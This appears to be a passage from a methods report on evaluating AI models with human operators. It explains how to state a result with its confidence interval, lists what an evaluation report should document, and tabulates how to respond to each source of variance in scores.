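A result is easier to interpret if the summary sentence states which people, tasks and conditions it applies to. For the 80-output study with fixed tasks, it might read: "On these ten tasks, people like our eight participants would average 62 out of 100 (95% interval 55 to 69), using one prompt and one run per task." The interval extends 6.8 points either side of the average, which is 2.36 standard errors rather than the usual 1.96 because there are only eight operators.

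The rest of the report should give:

- **Target.** Which tasks, people, wordings and scorers the result is meant to cover, and which of these factors the analysis treats as fixed.
- **Design.** The number of levels of each factor, which factors are crossed or nested, how many runs each prompt received, and what is missing and why.
- **Set-up.** The model identifier, service, dates, settings, system instructions and scaffold, along with the exact prompts and scoring instructions.
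- **Selection.** How the evaluator chose the wordings, scorer and model variant, and how many others they tried first.
- **Average and interval.** Which sources of variation the interval includes. An interval based only on reruns should say so.
- **Components.** Each variance with its own interval, the total, and whether the scale is probability or log-odds. Shares alone are not enough.
- **Comparisons.** The interval for the difference between models, with a statement of what they shared.
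- **Checks.** Results after leaving out one level at a time, and the scorer's agreement with human ratings or known answers.
- **Data.** Scores for each task and run, and the transcripts where privacy allows. The NIST draft encourages evaluators to consider publishing item-level results, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

How to act on the variance components depends on whether the aim is a more precise estimate or more consistent results for users.

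| Largest component | For a more precise estimate | For more consistent results | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Add tasks, or compare models on the same ones | Find the hard tasks and give them to a better model or a person | More tasks of the same kind don't fill gaps in what the benchmark covers |
| Operator | Recruit more people | Try training, or a product that asks for the missing information | A large component doesn't show that training works, which takes a separate trial |
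| Operator × task | Add people and tasks | Match people to the tasks they do well | One attempt per task can't show that a strength lasts |
| Prompt | Collect more prompts and run each fewer times | Supply a template | A template can leave out facts that only the user knows |
| Run | Add runs | Generate several answers and combine or check them | Repeats don't correct a mistake the model makes every time |
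| Scorer | Rotate several scorers within each person's outputs | Rewrite the scoring rules and check them against human ratings | Scorers may share the same error |
| Model × wording or scaffold | Test every model under several | Choose the model and the wording or scaffold together | There may be no single best model to report |
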